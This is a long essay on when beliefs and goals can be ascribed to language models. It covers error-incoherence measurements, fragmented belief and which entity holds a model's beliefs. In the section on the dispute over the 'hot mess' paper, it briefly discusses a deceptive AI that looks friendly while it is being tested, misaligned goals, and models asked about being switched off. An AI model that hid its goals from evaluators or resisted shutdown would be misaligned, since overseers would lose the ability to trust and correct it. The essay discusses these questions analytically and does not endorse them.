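Statisticians usually apply this to a model that they retrain many times. Hägele and colleagues keep the trained model fixed and repeat the question. They define error-incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance summed over all questions ÷ error summed over all questions

The result lies between 0, where every error is consistent, and 1, where the errors average out completely.

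For example, an answer to a question with four options can be written as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the rest. If A is correct, the target is (1, 0, 0, 0). A wrong choice differs from the target by 1 in two places, so its squared error is 2, and a correct choice has an error of 0.

| Model | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
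| Picks uniformly at random | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Right three times in four, otherwise picks a wrong option at random | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.417 | 0.83 |

For the model in the bottom row, the average answer is 0.75 for A and about 0.083 for each of the others, so its squared bias is 0.25² + 3 × 0.083², or about 0.083. Its error is 2 a quarter of the time, which averages 0.5. Subtracting the squared bias leaves a variance of about 0.417. (If all its mistakes were B, the score would be 0.75.) Pure guessing scores only 0.5 because the guesses average a quarter for each option, which is far from the target.

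In this example, the variance is also the probability that two attempts give different answers, which is 75% for the guesser and about 42% for the model that is usually right. The usually right model is therefore more orderly, even though its error-incoherence is higher. A model that was right 99 times in 100 would have an error-incoherence of about 0.99, although almost all of its answers would be the same. Error-incoherence describes the composition of a system's errors, not how disordered its behaviour is overall. An interpreter who confused the two would conclude that the most reliable model in the table was the hardest to interpret.

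A low score needs care too. For their main multiple-choice results, Hägele and colleagues asked the commercial models for the probability of each option, which gave them a chance to express uncertainty. A model that said 25% for every option on every attempt would have no variance, so it would score 0, the same as the model that always picks B. But the one is consistently unsure and the other consistently mistaken. (The main results also use a logarithmic measure of error instead of squared error, with similar trends.)

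### What the study found

The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family. These models were strong when the work began in summer 2025 but are well behind the best of late 2026. They answered multiple-choice questions from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They also repaired software in SWE-bench, where automatic tests checked their work, and answered questions about safety, such as whether they would object to being switched off.

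Each model answered each question at least 30 times. For GPQA and MMLU, the model made three attempts with each of ten sets of sample questions in the prompt, so a model whose answers changed with the samples in a perfectly regular way would still show variance. For SWE-bench, the researchers recorded which tests the model's code passed, so two quite different faulty repairs counted as the same outcome if they failed the same tests.

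Their most robust finding was that every model's error-incoherence rose with length when they sorted questions by how long the model reasoned or how many actions it took. When asked repeatedly about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt, though the researchers chose this example for its unusually high variance. Without answer options, the safety questions had no fixed target, so the researchers measured only how much the answers varied in meaning, which also generally increased with length.

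Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain the whole trend. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* examines the sorting by reasoning length and argues that the experiments leave the paper's conclusion underdetermined. Hägele and colleagues partly address the problem of difficulty by comparing, for each question, the attempts that were longer than the median with the shorter ones. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence, though the two groups were about equally accurate. Differences between questions can't explain this gap. But the comparison doesn't show that long reasoning causes scattered errors, since a model may reason longer on just those attempts where it has started to waver.

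The results for model size are mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty, and on easy MMLU questions their remaining errors were also more consistent. On the hardest questions, bias shrank faster than variance as model size increased, so error-incoherence stayed level or rose, though that trend was noisy. Gemma 3, another open family, behaved similarly, but Llama 3 was an exception on MMLU. These results are compatible with the finding, from a different kind of test, that stronger models' decisions are easier to predict from a single belief, because error-incoherence excludes correct answers.

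The team also trained small models, with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function. The function had four variables. Each model was run from 4,096 starting points and had to continue from its own previous steps. As the models grew, they ended closer to the lowest point, and their bias fell much faster than their variance. The variance came from the different starting points, not from random sampling, because the models always chose their most likely next token. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the right objective before they could pursue it reliably.

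Raising the reasoning budget, a setting that lets a user ask for more thinking, slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. This effect was far smaller than the effect of natural variation in reasoning length. The researchers suspect that bigger budgets give a model more chances to notice and correct its mistakes.

Averaging several attempts, which researchers call ensembling, worked much better. With o4-mini on GPQA, variance was inversely proportional to the number of attempts averaged, up to 32, and bias stayed the same. For the model in the table that is right three times in four, averaging 32 attempts would cut the variance from 0.417 to 0.013 and the error-incoherence from 0.83 to about 0.14. It would also cut the guesser's error-incoherence to about 0.03, because the averaged answer would settle at roughly 25% for each option. So averaging can make a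 system consistent without giving it anything worth calling an opinion. It is also little use to an agent in the middle of a task, because many actions can't be undone.

### The dispute over what the errors show

The paper's abstract predicts that future AI will sometimes cause industrial accidents but will be less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. The main published criticism, RobertM's *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026), accepts the finding about length but rejects most of the rest. RobertM argues that the paper switches between its technical definition of incoherence and the ordinary meaning of the word. A model with a tiny bias and a somewhat larger variance would count as highly "incoherent" even if it rarely made mistakes.

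In replies under the post, members of the research team conceded part of this. One said that "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name. The paper's abstract originally used "incoherence" and now uses "error-incoherence". The team also revised its blog post to describe the relationship between error-incoherence and model size as inconsistent, which seems right. RobertM had noted that, for Gemma 3, error-incoherence fell with model size in four of the five groups of questions. The team replied that two of the three main comparisons showed a clear rise, but those two were the 2023 survey of opinions and the optimiser experiment.

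RobertM also objects to treating every consistent error as a sign of a wrong goal. The smallest models in the optimiser experiment missed the lowest point because they weren't capable of reaching it. Similarly, a bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high is biased but has no goal. The objection is sound, and it applies equally to beliefs. If an error is consistent, a belief or goal might explain it, but a simple defect may explain it just as well.

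Some variation, however, is deliberate. A commenter under RobertM's post points out that the best strategy in many games is to choose at random. A good player of rock-paper-scissors plays each move a third of the time. If a win with rock took twice as many points from the loser, the safest odds would shift to half paper and a quarter each for rock and scissors. Unlike the rain assistant's odds, which never change, the player's odds change for a good reason, so an interpreter can use them to infer beliefs and goals even though each move is unpredictable.

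Another commenter argues that scattered errors could still be evidence against a hidden goal. A system that is good at achieving its goal has no reason to vary its results unless doing so helps, so a system with the wrong goal would fail in the same way each time. The commenter's example is an agent in a platform game that learned to move right instead of pursuing a coin. RobertM answers that a deceptive system would look friendly for as long as anyone was measuring it, so its errors in tests would be genuine mistakes, and their scatter would not be evidence about its goal. A member of the team replied that deception counts as bias, because the system would consistently bring about an outcome that nobody wanted. That is correct by definition, but it helps only if the tests include the occasions when the system acts on its goal.

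Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that bias exists only relative to a known target, such as a correct answer or a passed test, so hidden or open-ended goals are hard to study this way. They also believe their tasks involved little reward misspecification, meaning that what training rewarded was close to what people wanted. Where training rewards the wrong thing, they expect consistent errors to dominate as models improve. So their results have little bearing on cases where a system has learned a bad goal exactly as it was trained to.

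### Evidence from newer models

Nobody appears to have published the same measurement for newer models, but several studies have repeated tasks and looked at how the failures were distributed. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026) tested GPT-5.1 four times on 200 questions that called for a scientific simulator. The model got 42 questions right every time, 40 wrong every time, and 118 right only some of the time. These figures imply that the questions it always failed account for 36% to 44% of its wrong answers, so most of its errors were on questions it got right in at least one other run.

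Other results look more systematic. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions that required them to search for and combine facts. An agent counted as consistent on a question if it used at most two different sequences of actions in the ten runs. By that standard, 61% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's errors were consistent, compared with 25% for the older and less accurate Llama 3.1 70B. Taking a majority vote among three runs improved accuracy by at most two percentage points, because a vote can't correct a mistake that most of the runs share. On the hardest questions, about 30% of the answers counted as consistent errors were actually correct but in a different form, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul".

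*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) examined whether ten leading models applied a concept the same way when they produced something and when they later judged it. In a clinical test, the more self-consistent models were also more vulnerable to mistakes.

Mehta's study of programming agents offers the best evidence of false beliefs. It covered 50 SWE-bench tasks with five attempts at each. On 19 tasks, GPT-5 submitted a repair every time and every repair failed. These attempts made up 68% of its failed attempts, and the equivalent share was 80% for Llama 4, 40% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 16% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Mehta concludes that the agents were repeating the same misreading. The failed repairs were much more alike than repairs to unrelated bugs, but any two attempts at the same bug will tend to change the same code, so this similarity is weaker evidence than it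 seems. Another experiment provides stronger evidence. Mehta had Claude and GPT-5 state their understanding of the bug before they edited anything, which ought to help an agent that has merely been careless. Success rates barely changed, going from 65.2% to 64.8% for Claude and from 44.4% to 46.0% for GPT-5.

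## How much coherence an ascription needs

A programming agent that misreads a bug report the same way five times out of five seems to believe its misreading. Most people would probably still say so if it happened four times out of five, but hardly anyone would if it happened once. The ascription stops being a good one somewhere in between, and philosophers disagree about where that point is and what determines it.

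### Why perfection is too much to ask

People don't have perfectly coherent beliefs. They often judge "A and B" to be more probable than A alone, which it can't be, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. They also contradict themselves without noticing. Hoek's *Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions* describes Joe, who knows that he has to go to Sarah's birthday party and that her birthday is this Wednesday, but hasn't put the two together. To find out whether he is free on Wednesday evening, he looks in his diary, finds nothing there and concludes that he is. His beliefs are now inconsistent, but it would be absurd to say that he has none. Hoek adds that buying a calculator makes sense only for someone who falls short of ideal rationality, since an ideal reasoner would already know the answers.

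More effort wouldn't make anyone's beliefs fully coherent. Cherniak (1981), in *Minimal Rationality*, points out that any belief has infinitely many logical consequences, and that most of them are too long for anyone to state in a lifetime. Checking for contradictions is hard too, because comparing beliefs two at a time isn't enough. Any two of "it will rain or snow", "it won't rain" and "it won't snow" are compatible, but all three can't be true together. The obvious method is to list every combination of true and false for the basic claims, and look for one that makes all the beliefs true. With n independent claims there are 2ⁿ combinations, which is 1,024 for ten claims and about 3.5 × 10⁴¹ for 138. In a later book, Cherniak imagined a computer that checks each combination in the time light takes to cross a proton, and even this computer would need more than twenty billion years for 138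 claims.

Computer scientists call this task the satisfiability problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, it also arises in checking whether the requirements for a conference schedule can all be met. Cleverer methods solve many large cases quickly by exploiting their structure, but nobody knows a method that is fast on every case. Until October 2026, many researchers assumed that the time needed in the worst case had to grow exponentially with the number of claims. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted that assumption for a standard version of the problem, using an algorithm found by an internal Claude model. OpenAI had announced its own refutation a day earlier. The practical difficulty remains. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm still amounts to exhaustive search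 on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. And once beliefs involve words like "all" and "some", there is no general method for checking consistency, even a slow one.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* reports that some epistemologists doubt that people ought to be completely consistent, since nobody could check all their beliefs for consistency. Cherniak thinks that trying to be completely consistent would be irrational for any creature that has limited time and wants to survive.

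### Some, but not all

Requiring no rationality at all would be just as bad. Cherniak considers the theory that people believe whatever they would affirm, and nothing else. With such a theory, we could predict what someone would say when asked, but we would have no reason to expect them to act on it. This matters for chatbots because their affirmations are so easy to collect.

Cherniak's proposal lies between these extremes. He says that an agent would attempt some, but not necessarily all, of the actions that seem appropriate given its beliefs and desires. It would also draw some of the useful inferences from its beliefs and remove some of the contradictions among them. Suppose an observer ascribes to someone the beliefs that it is raining, that the dam will break if it rains, and that they are standing below the dam and would drown if it broke, along with the desire not to die. If the person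 could never conclude that the dam will break, they could never flee for that reason, and the observer would have gained nothing by ascribing these beliefs to them.

But a system can easily meet the "some" requirement by accident. On about one evening in 200, the random rain assistant will state a chance of rain within five points of 70%, offer within five cents of 70 cents for the ticket and recommend the umbrella. Over a year or two, it will do several things that suit a belief that rain is likely, and just as many that suit a belief in drought. Cherniak therefore also requires "negative rationality", meaning that a believer must not attempt too many actions that are inappropriate given its beliefs.

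Dennett compared allowing a few failures of inference to a chess rule permitting a few illegal moves, to argue that any limit on their number would be arbitrary. Cherniak replies that which failures matter depends on the creature's psychology. People find some inferences much harder than others, and failing at a hard one hardly counts against ascribing beliefs to them. In 1981 nobody knew whether Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, followed from the axioms of arithmetic, but nobody concluded that mathematicians didn't accept the axioms. It also matters whether the person has the relevant beliefs in mind together. A man who is thinking both that he is playing the trumpet and that his playing will anger the landlord should conclude that he will anger the landlord. If the second belief is only in his memory, his failure to draw that conclusion is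 much less surprising.

Otto, the plant worker who saw the red light and remembered the instruction to evacuate but never thought of giving the order, is a hard case for this proposal. He had both beliefs in mind, the inference was very easy, and lives depended on it, so by Cherniak's standard this is about the worst single failure possible. But if Otto can recite the instruction, teach it to a trainee and explain afterwards what he should have done, he has drawn some of the apt inferences, and one lapse doesn't show that he lacks the belief. If he failed to give the order every time the light flashed, Cherniak would say that he didn't believe the instruction. Both verdicts seem right, but they leave open whether Otto believes the instruction if he responds to half the flashes.

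The proposal is harder to apply to machines than to people, because it relies on knowing which inferences are easy for the creature. We know this about people from long acquaintance. A language model's order of difficulty may be quite different, and researchers have to discover it before they can say which failures are serious. Cherniak leaves open whether there is any inference that every believer must be able to make. Evnine argues in *The Universality of Logic* that there are some, and that a creature that found them too difficult would not be rational at all. If he is right, a rational machine's order of difficulty can differ from ours only up to a point.

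Even for people, Hoek finds it difficult to say which inferences a minimally rational believer must make. Suppose Joe believes that a box contains exactly thirteen cartons of a dozen eggs. He need not believe that it contains 156 eggs, since he may never have done the sum. But anyone can add twelve to a number, and twelve such additions lead from 12 to 156. If believers must accept every easy consequence of what they believe, and then every easy consequence of that, Joe must believe there are 156 eggs, and the minimal standard becomes as strict as the ideal one. Hoek therefore requires only inferences that take no effort, such as the step from "tigers and zebras are striped" to "tigers are striped". A chain of these inferences also takes no effort, so the same problem does not arise.

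That raises the question of which inferential steps take no effort, and Hoek objects that theories based on rules of logic draw the line arbitrarily. His own theory treats beliefs as answers to questions. Joe has an answer to "how many cartons?" but has not asked "how many eggs?" An inference can be hard because the believer lacks the concepts to ask the relevant question, the question is too big, or nothing prompts the believer to ask it. Researchers can therefore vary the questions they ask a model. If it misses a consequence but gets it as soon as someone asks the right question, it probably had the information but did not search for it.

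### Partly believing

Cherniak's conditions are vague, but they are still conditions that a believer either meets or fails. Another response to borderline cases is to let belief itself come in degrees. (These are different from credences. A person can half-have the belief that rain is certain.)

Stich's account allows for this, because it judges believers by their similarity to ourselves, and similarity is a matter of degree. He discusses an example from Dennett in which Jacques shoots Pierre in Trafalgar Square. Sherlock arrests Jacques on the spot, Tom reads about it in the *Times*, and Boris reads about it in *Pravda*. All four believe that a Frenchman has committed a murder in Trafalgar Square. Dennett argued that belief can't be a particular kind of inner state, since these four men have so little in common. Stich replies that their states only have to be similar enough for the purposes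 of the conversation. Boris and Sherlock believe the same thing if we want to know who will be surprised by tomorrow's headline, but the difference between them matters a great deal if we want someone to pick the killer out of a line-up.

In *In-Between Believing* (2001), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that people are often in a state where it isn't quite accurate to say either that they believe something or that they don't. One of his cases, from *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, concerns a man called Ben, who has learned from an email that he can't use the bridge on his usual route to work. He drives there anyway, remembers the email when he sees the bridge, and does the same thing the next day. He also forgets to allow extra time for the journey, and he persuades his wife to collect the dry cleaning without realising that his new route would take him right past the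 cleaners.

*A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* treats believing something as having enough of the dispositions that typically go with it. Suppose Ben plans his mornings and errands as if a bridge were open. If a colleague asked him, he would presumably say that it is closed and mean it, and he isn't puzzled when he finds it shut. Ben has only some of the dispositions that go with believing the bridge is closed, so for Schwitzgebel it is not quite right to say either that someone like him believes it or that he doesn't.

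Describing Ben as having a middling credence that the bridge is closed gets nearly everything about him wrong. Someone who thought the chances were even would leave early or check the traffic, and would refuse to bet much either way. Ben doesn't leave early or check the traffic, and if offered a bet he would remember the email and stake a good deal. Another possibility is that he gains the belief whenever something reminds him and loses it again by the next morning. Darrell Rowbottom has proposed this kind of switching for another much-discussed case, a woman called Juliet who sincerely says that all races are equally intelligent but often acts as though they weren't. This account fits Ben's forehead-smacking quite well, but it is less convincing about what he believes while asleep, when he would say the right thing if woken and do the wrong thing if left to get up on his own.

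Whether "he partly believes it" answers the question depends on what comes next. If Schwitzgebel said only that Ben was in between, we would know less than before, because the phrase would also fit a man who drove the right way but told everyone that the bridge was open. The useful part is the list of what Ben will and won't do. Ben's wife can tell from it that she should send him a message at breakfast and needn't explain about the bridge again, and for her purposes she doesn't also need to settle whether he believes it.

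The problem is that almost anything can be said to "partly believe" something. The swayed rain assistant has some of the dispositions of a system that believes rain is likely, but calling it a partial believer adds nothing to what we know from the list of its trigger words. Ben's lapses, by contrast, follow from an ordinary habit of driving one way to work, and we can't explain what he does when he notices the bridge without mentioning what he learned from the email.

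### When a system fails a test

Arguments about language models usually concern failures of a more specific kind. A model does well on some test of, say, reasoning about what other people believe. Then someone changes a detail in the questions and the model gets them wrong. Many critics conclude that it never had the ability. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, call this the robustness strategy and set it out as follows:

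1. If a model has a certain capacity, it should perform robustly on every type of task for which that capacity is enough.
2. The model fails on a task of this type.
3. So we should be less confident that it has the capacity, because the capacity is no longer the best explanation of its successes.

Grzankowski and colleagues illustrate the strategy with a student who does well on a tutor's arithmetic tests but scores no better than chance on other teachers' tests. The tutor reasonably starts to wonder whether the student is cheating or has memorised the answers to the tutor's reused questions. They accept that the strategy can work in principle, but think that critics of language models apply it too quickly.

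The opening premise requires success on *every* type of task, the sort of demand that Cherniak showed no believer could meet. Linguists since Noam Chomsky have distinguished competence, the underlying knowledge or ability, from performance, what someone does on a given occasion. A tired speaker who loses track of a long sentence still knows the grammar. Grzankowski and colleagues cite Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf, who apply the distinction to language models. Extra demands in a task, limits on computation or interference between internal processes may hide an ability that a model has.

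The premise also assumes that we know which tasks a capacity is enough for. People usually feel uncomfortable when they see evidence against something they believe. If that discomfort is part of what belief is, a machine without it fails a test of belief, but if belief requires only making assertions or choosing according to circumstances, a simple chess computer passes. Grzankowski and colleagues call this the specificity problem. No experiment can solve it, because the problem is what the experiment should test for.

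A model may fail a task because it lacks some ability other than the one being tested. Language models became notorious for miscounting the letter r in "strawberry", but a model doesn't receive the word as letters. It may receive three tokens, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", so it may miscount the letters even if it can count, much as a person who has only heard a surname may not know how many l's it has. Researchers can test this explanation by typing the word with spaces between the letters. If the tokens cause the mistake, the model should do better.

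A failure should usually lower our confidence that a model has a capacity, but the size of the drop depends almost entirely on how likely a capable model was to fail. Suppose we are 80% confident that a model has some capacity. A model with the capacity would fail one in ten tasks that test it, and a model without it, relying on shortcuts, would fail half. One failure should lower our confidence to about 44%, and a second, independent failure to about 14%. But if the task contains an obstacle like the one in "strawberry", so that even a model with the capacity would fail 45% of the time, one failure should lower our confidence only to 78%.

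When psychologists showed people lists of words such as "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream", many later remembered seeing "sleep", which wasn't there. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, people readily answer "two", although it was Noah's Ark. Some early or small language models gave the same answer. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon about to operate on his injured son says "that boy is my son". The intended answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Language models have given that answer even when the riddle said that the mother, not the father, had died. Grzankowski and colleagues suggest that models and people make the same sort of mistake, by matching a question too quickly to an answer they have learned. Failing the riddle doesn't prove that models can't reason, any more than failing the Moses question proves that people can't.

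This reply works better for some errors than for others. People are less likely than models to get the altered riddle wrong, as Grzankowski and colleagues admit. We also have independent evidence that people know about Noah, because they correct themselves as soon as someone points out the mistake and don't repeat it a minute later. A model can be tested the same way, but its agreement when corrected is weak evidence, since chatbots often agree with wrong corrections. Getting the next altered riddle right would be better evidence.

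It can also be too easy to excuse a failure as a performance error rather than a lack of competence. If every failure is excused this way, nothing could show that a system lacks the competence, and ascribing it would no longer predict anything. An excuse should therefore predict where else the system will fail and what would make it succeed. For example, a tutor could reasonably say that a student understands arithmetic but is put off by other teachers' handwriting only if the student did better when the questions were typed.

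The robustness strategy therefore succeeds against the student, who fails on everything the tutor didn't set, as we would expect if the answers were memorised. It succeeds against the swayed assistant for the same reason. Grzankowski and colleagues grant that a sufficiently catastrophic pattern of errors would be strong evidence that a model lacks a capacity. Their judgement that arguments from a lack of robustness are weak holds for single failures but not for broad ones. In practice, it can be difficult to tell how broad a failure is. A familiar test with the names changed may still be close enough to the training data for a model to pass from memory, and nobody has a principled way of saying how different a new test must be.

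### What fixes the threshold

If Stich is right, how much coherence an ascription needs depends partly on why we are making it. An assistant might forecast rain but fail to pack an umbrella. Someone who only reads its forecasts loses little by saying that it believes rain is likely, but someone who also relies on it to pack their bag will be left without an umbrella. Our purpose determines only how much error we will tolerate, though. If it also determined whether the ascription was true, then a lectern would want to stay where it is whenever someone was content to say so.

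The robustness strategy makes the threshold depend on rival explanations. Suppose an observer has only heard people ask the swayed assistant about "risk". The observer has good grounds to say that it expects rain, but loses them on discovering the trigger words. It would be odd if this discovery changed what the assistant believed. The trigger words were already the better explanation, just as Dennett's patterns exist whether or not anyone finds them. The rivals we know about determine how confident we should be in an ascription, but whether it is true depends on the system, including what it would do in untried situations and, as Cherniak insisted, which inferences are difficult for it.

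No fixed rate of successful prediction can serve as the threshold for ascribing a belief, because the reason for each failure matters. Suppose an agent misreads a bug report in four attempts out of five. If it ran out of time on the other attempt before it could edit anything, that attempt is no evidence against the belief. If it instead read the report correctly and fixed the bug, and the only difference was the random choice of its first few words, it would be more accurate to say that the agent tends to misread the report than that it believes the misreading.

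## Divided states, and which entity holds them

The divided rain assistant is perfectly reliable within each task, so repeating or rewording a question would not reveal the conflict. It appears only when someone compares the assistant's stated 70% chance of rain with its 40-cent price for the ticket and its advice to leave the umbrella at home. People's beliefs are often divided in the same way, and the standard example in philosophy involves a person's beliefs about a street in New Jersey.

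### Two maps of Princeton

In "Logic for Equivocators" (1982), David Lewis described three beliefs he had once held about Princeton. He thought that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant to within 20 degrees. If the first two beliefs were true, the street and the tracks would differ in direction by at least 50 degrees, so the three beliefs can't all be true.

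Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, imagines how Lewis would act on his inconsistent beliefs about the town. Asked which way is north while walking along Nassau Street, Lewis points across the street. Asked on the train, he points along the tracks. To get from one to the other, he always sets off at right angles. He acts as if he had two ordinary maps, one that he uses in the street, on which both the street and the tracks run east–west, and one that he uses on the train, on which both run north–south. Lewis wrote of such a body of beliefs, "It appears now as one consistent corpus, now as another." A single, inconsistent picture of the town is a less useful explanation, because it is hard to say how anyone with an impossible picture would act, and Lewis doesn't choose directions at random or read up on exotic geometry.

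Robert Stalnaker defended a similar view in *Inquiry* (1984). Elga and Rayo quote his premise that an agent believes whatever at least one of its belief states entails. By this rule, Lewis believed that the tracks ran north–south and believed that they ran east–west, but he never believed that they did both, because neither map showed that. He could also miss an obvious conclusion if its two premises were on different maps. Stalnaker hoped this would help explain why people don't know every logical and mathematical truth. Bjerring and Tang (2023), in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, argue that his explanation fails, though they grant fragmentation in all but an extreme form.

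More than one map can guide behaviour at the same time. Egan adapts an example of Stalnaker's about a chess player, here called Ron, who plays expertly while giving his classmates sincere but terrible advice about their own games. Ron uses good information for his moves and bad information for his advice. Time and place don't separate the two, so a description of his beliefs has to link each body of information to a task.

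Egan has argued since 2008 that divided beliefs can limit the damage from an unreliable source. Suppose an assistant automatically believes whatever it reads on web pages. It would do less harm if those beliefs guided only its summaries than if they also guided its purchases. But the same division may also keep good evidence from influencing all the tasks it is relevant to.

### Tying information to tasks

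Elga and Rayo describe divided minds with an "access table". Each row pairs an elicitation condition, such as a kind of question or choice, with the information available to the agent in that condition. The agent should act in whatever way best serves its desires, given the information in that row.

One of their examples is a witness who confidently picks thin, bearded men out of line-ups but, working with a police artist, confidently describes a fat man with no beard. If we say she believes the culprit had a beard, we will wrongly predict her description to the artist. If we say she is unsure, we will wrongly expect her to hesitate. Saying she believes both things would not distinguish her from a second witness who picks beardless men and describes bearded ones. An access table does distinguish them, because it records which information each witness has access to for each task.

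In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2021), Elga and Rayo put a full set of credences in each row. A table for the divided assistant needs only its credence in rain:

| Task | Credence in rain | A further prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Answering a direct question | 0.7 | It puts the chance of a dry day at 30% |
| Pricing a bet | 0.4 | It offers 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the day is dry |
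| Advising the user | 0.2 or less | It says to go ahead with a picnic, if cancelling is as bad as losing $1 and a wet picnic as bad as losing $3 |

No single credence produces all three answers. A credence of 0.4, for example, fits the bet, but an assistant with that credence should recommend the umbrella. Averaging the three figures gives about 0.43, which fits none of the answers.

The predictions in the last column also help test a possibility raised earlier, that the assistant has a credence of 0.7 throughout and simply dislikes betting. In that case it should offer less than 30 cents for the dry-day ticket, because it would think a dry day unlikely and would dislike that bet too. If its credence is 0.4 when it bets, it should offer 60 cents.

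Stalnaker's rule implies that the divided assistant believes rain is likely, because one row of its table supports that belief. Elga and Rayo think this rule is too simple. They would ascribe the belief only if the table predicted enough of the behaviour that normally goes with it. This makes the assistant a case of what Schwitzgebel calls in-between believing, though the table gives more information about the assistant than either verdict does.

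Language models are divided in similar ways. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports tests in which an agent had to navigate a grid containing walls, a key and a door. The researchers separately showed the model the same scene and asked it questions from a list of 38, such as whether a particular move would hit a wall. In some cases the model could report the relevant facts, but those facts did not determine its move. Because each question needed a separate run of the model, the questions may have drawn out information that played no part in the original decision. That would be a serious problem for anyone looking for the single belief behind the move, but not for an access table, which lists the report and the move in different rows.

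### When the table becomes a list

Suppose the user asks about the picnic and the assistant says to cancel it. We could make the table fit this answer by giving picnics their own row. If the assistant then said to go ahead with a garden party, we could add a row for garden parties. After 300 answers we might have 300 rows, and the table would be a transcript with a credence beside each line, which wouldn't help us predict the next answer.

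Elga and Rayo want the conditions to be narrow enough to account for as much of the agent's rational behaviour as possible, but broad enough for the table to remain a systematic description. Egan adds that there must be something a subject could do that would make it wrong to explain its behaviour by beliefs at all. Other philosophers want the rows to match real divisions in how the mind stores information. Elga and Rayo don't require this, partly because they want to allow that creatures built very differently can have the same information. This neutrality is convenient for comparing people with machines, but it means we can use only behaviour to decide when to stop adding rows.

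A short table isn't enough to ascribe belief either. The swayed assistant needs only two rows, one for worrying words such as "risk", with a credence of 0.8, and one for reassuring words such as "chance", with a credence of 0.1. These rows reproduce all its answers, so by economy alone it would be a better candidate for belief than the divided assistant, which needs three. But the two credences may not depend on the weather. If the radar showed a clear sky, both would presumably stay the same, in which case neither carries information about rain. If both fell sharply, the swayed assistant would start to resemble Lewis with his two maps.

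So an access table should also record how each row changes with evidence, as Egan recommends. In *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026), researchers told language models a rate and measured how much new evidence it took to change the models' predictions. They used two questions that an ideal reasoner would answer identically, but the models kept to the rate whatever the evidence under one question and gave it as much weight as 54 observations under the other. If the rate is a 70% chance of success and ten failures follow, a rate worth 54 observations should fall to (0.7 × 54) ÷ 64, or about 59%, while the fixed rate stays at 70%. Before the failures, the two states would have looked like the same belief. The researchers tested nine open models with up to 32 billion parameters, and the larger ones handled the evidence no better than the smaller ones.

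### Model, instance and persona

Using an access table means assuming that all its rows belong to one subject. If one forecaster had stated the 70% and another had priced the ticket at 40 cents, they would disagree, but nobody would call either of them incoherent. Egan asks how divided a mind can be before we should describe it as several agents taking turns with one body. This question rarely comes up with people, but it does immediately with language models, because a company runs the same trained model in a vast number of conversations at once.

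Chalmers considers several candidates, including the trained model itself, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), which Congdon (2025) quotes at length in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*. According to Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, he rejects the model because it is an abstract mathematical object, doesn't change during a conversation, and behaves very differently in different contexts. Goldstein and Lederman agree that no set of beliefs and desires adequately predicts what a model does in every context. They look for entities whose behaviour a fairly simple and coherent set does predict, without dividing the system too finely, and settle on individual conversations.

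A particular computer is no better a candidate for the believer, since successive replies in one conversation may come from New York, Texas and California, and one chip may serve many users at once. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* compares a conversation to an Amazon shopping cart, which is a real and lasting thing that customers can use even though machines around the world maintain it. On this view, the believer is an instance, the model as it runs in one conversation, wherever the computing happens.

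Chalmers prefers what he calls a thread, a series of instances in which each takes over the conversation's history from the one before. A thread can continue when the model changes partway through, as when a service passes a hard question to a slower model. Beckmann and Butlin think a change of model brings a new mind. As a model writes, it stores internal results for each token and uses them later. When Claude had to find a rhyme for "grab it", its internal activity represented "rabbit" before it began the line, and this plan shaped the words that followed. A different model that took over after the line's first words, "His hunger", would receive those words without the plan, and might well end the line with "habit".

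Both views treat the conversation as the natural unit, but a model's character can change within a conversation. Chalmers often hears from people who believe that a conscious being, whom he calls "Aura", has emerged from their long exchanges with a chatbot. Beckmann and Butlin define a persona as a stable set of dispositions that we can recognise again and interpret as a character with broadly coherent beliefs and values. The helpful assistant is one persona, and Aura may be another. Beckmann and Butlin propose two further candidates for the entity that holds the beliefs. The first is a persona within a single conversation, so a conversation that drifts from the assistant to Aura contains two minds in succession. The second is a persona across all the conversations in which a model adopts it, so everyone who talks to Aura on the same model talks to the same mind.

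The choice between these candidates determines what counts as incoherence. Suppose two users talk to the same model about different things, but both conversations contain the same weather data. In its assistant persona, the model gives a 70% chance of rain in conversation A and 40% in conversation B. Later in conversation A, the model drifts into another persona and gives 10%, without any new evidence.

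| Who holds the beliefs | 70% in A and 40% in B | 70%, then 10%, in A |
|---|---|---|
| The trained model | Incoherence | Incoherence |
| The instance | Disagreement | Incoherence |
| The persona in one conversation | Disagreement | Disagreement |
| The persona across conversations | Incoherence | Disagreement |

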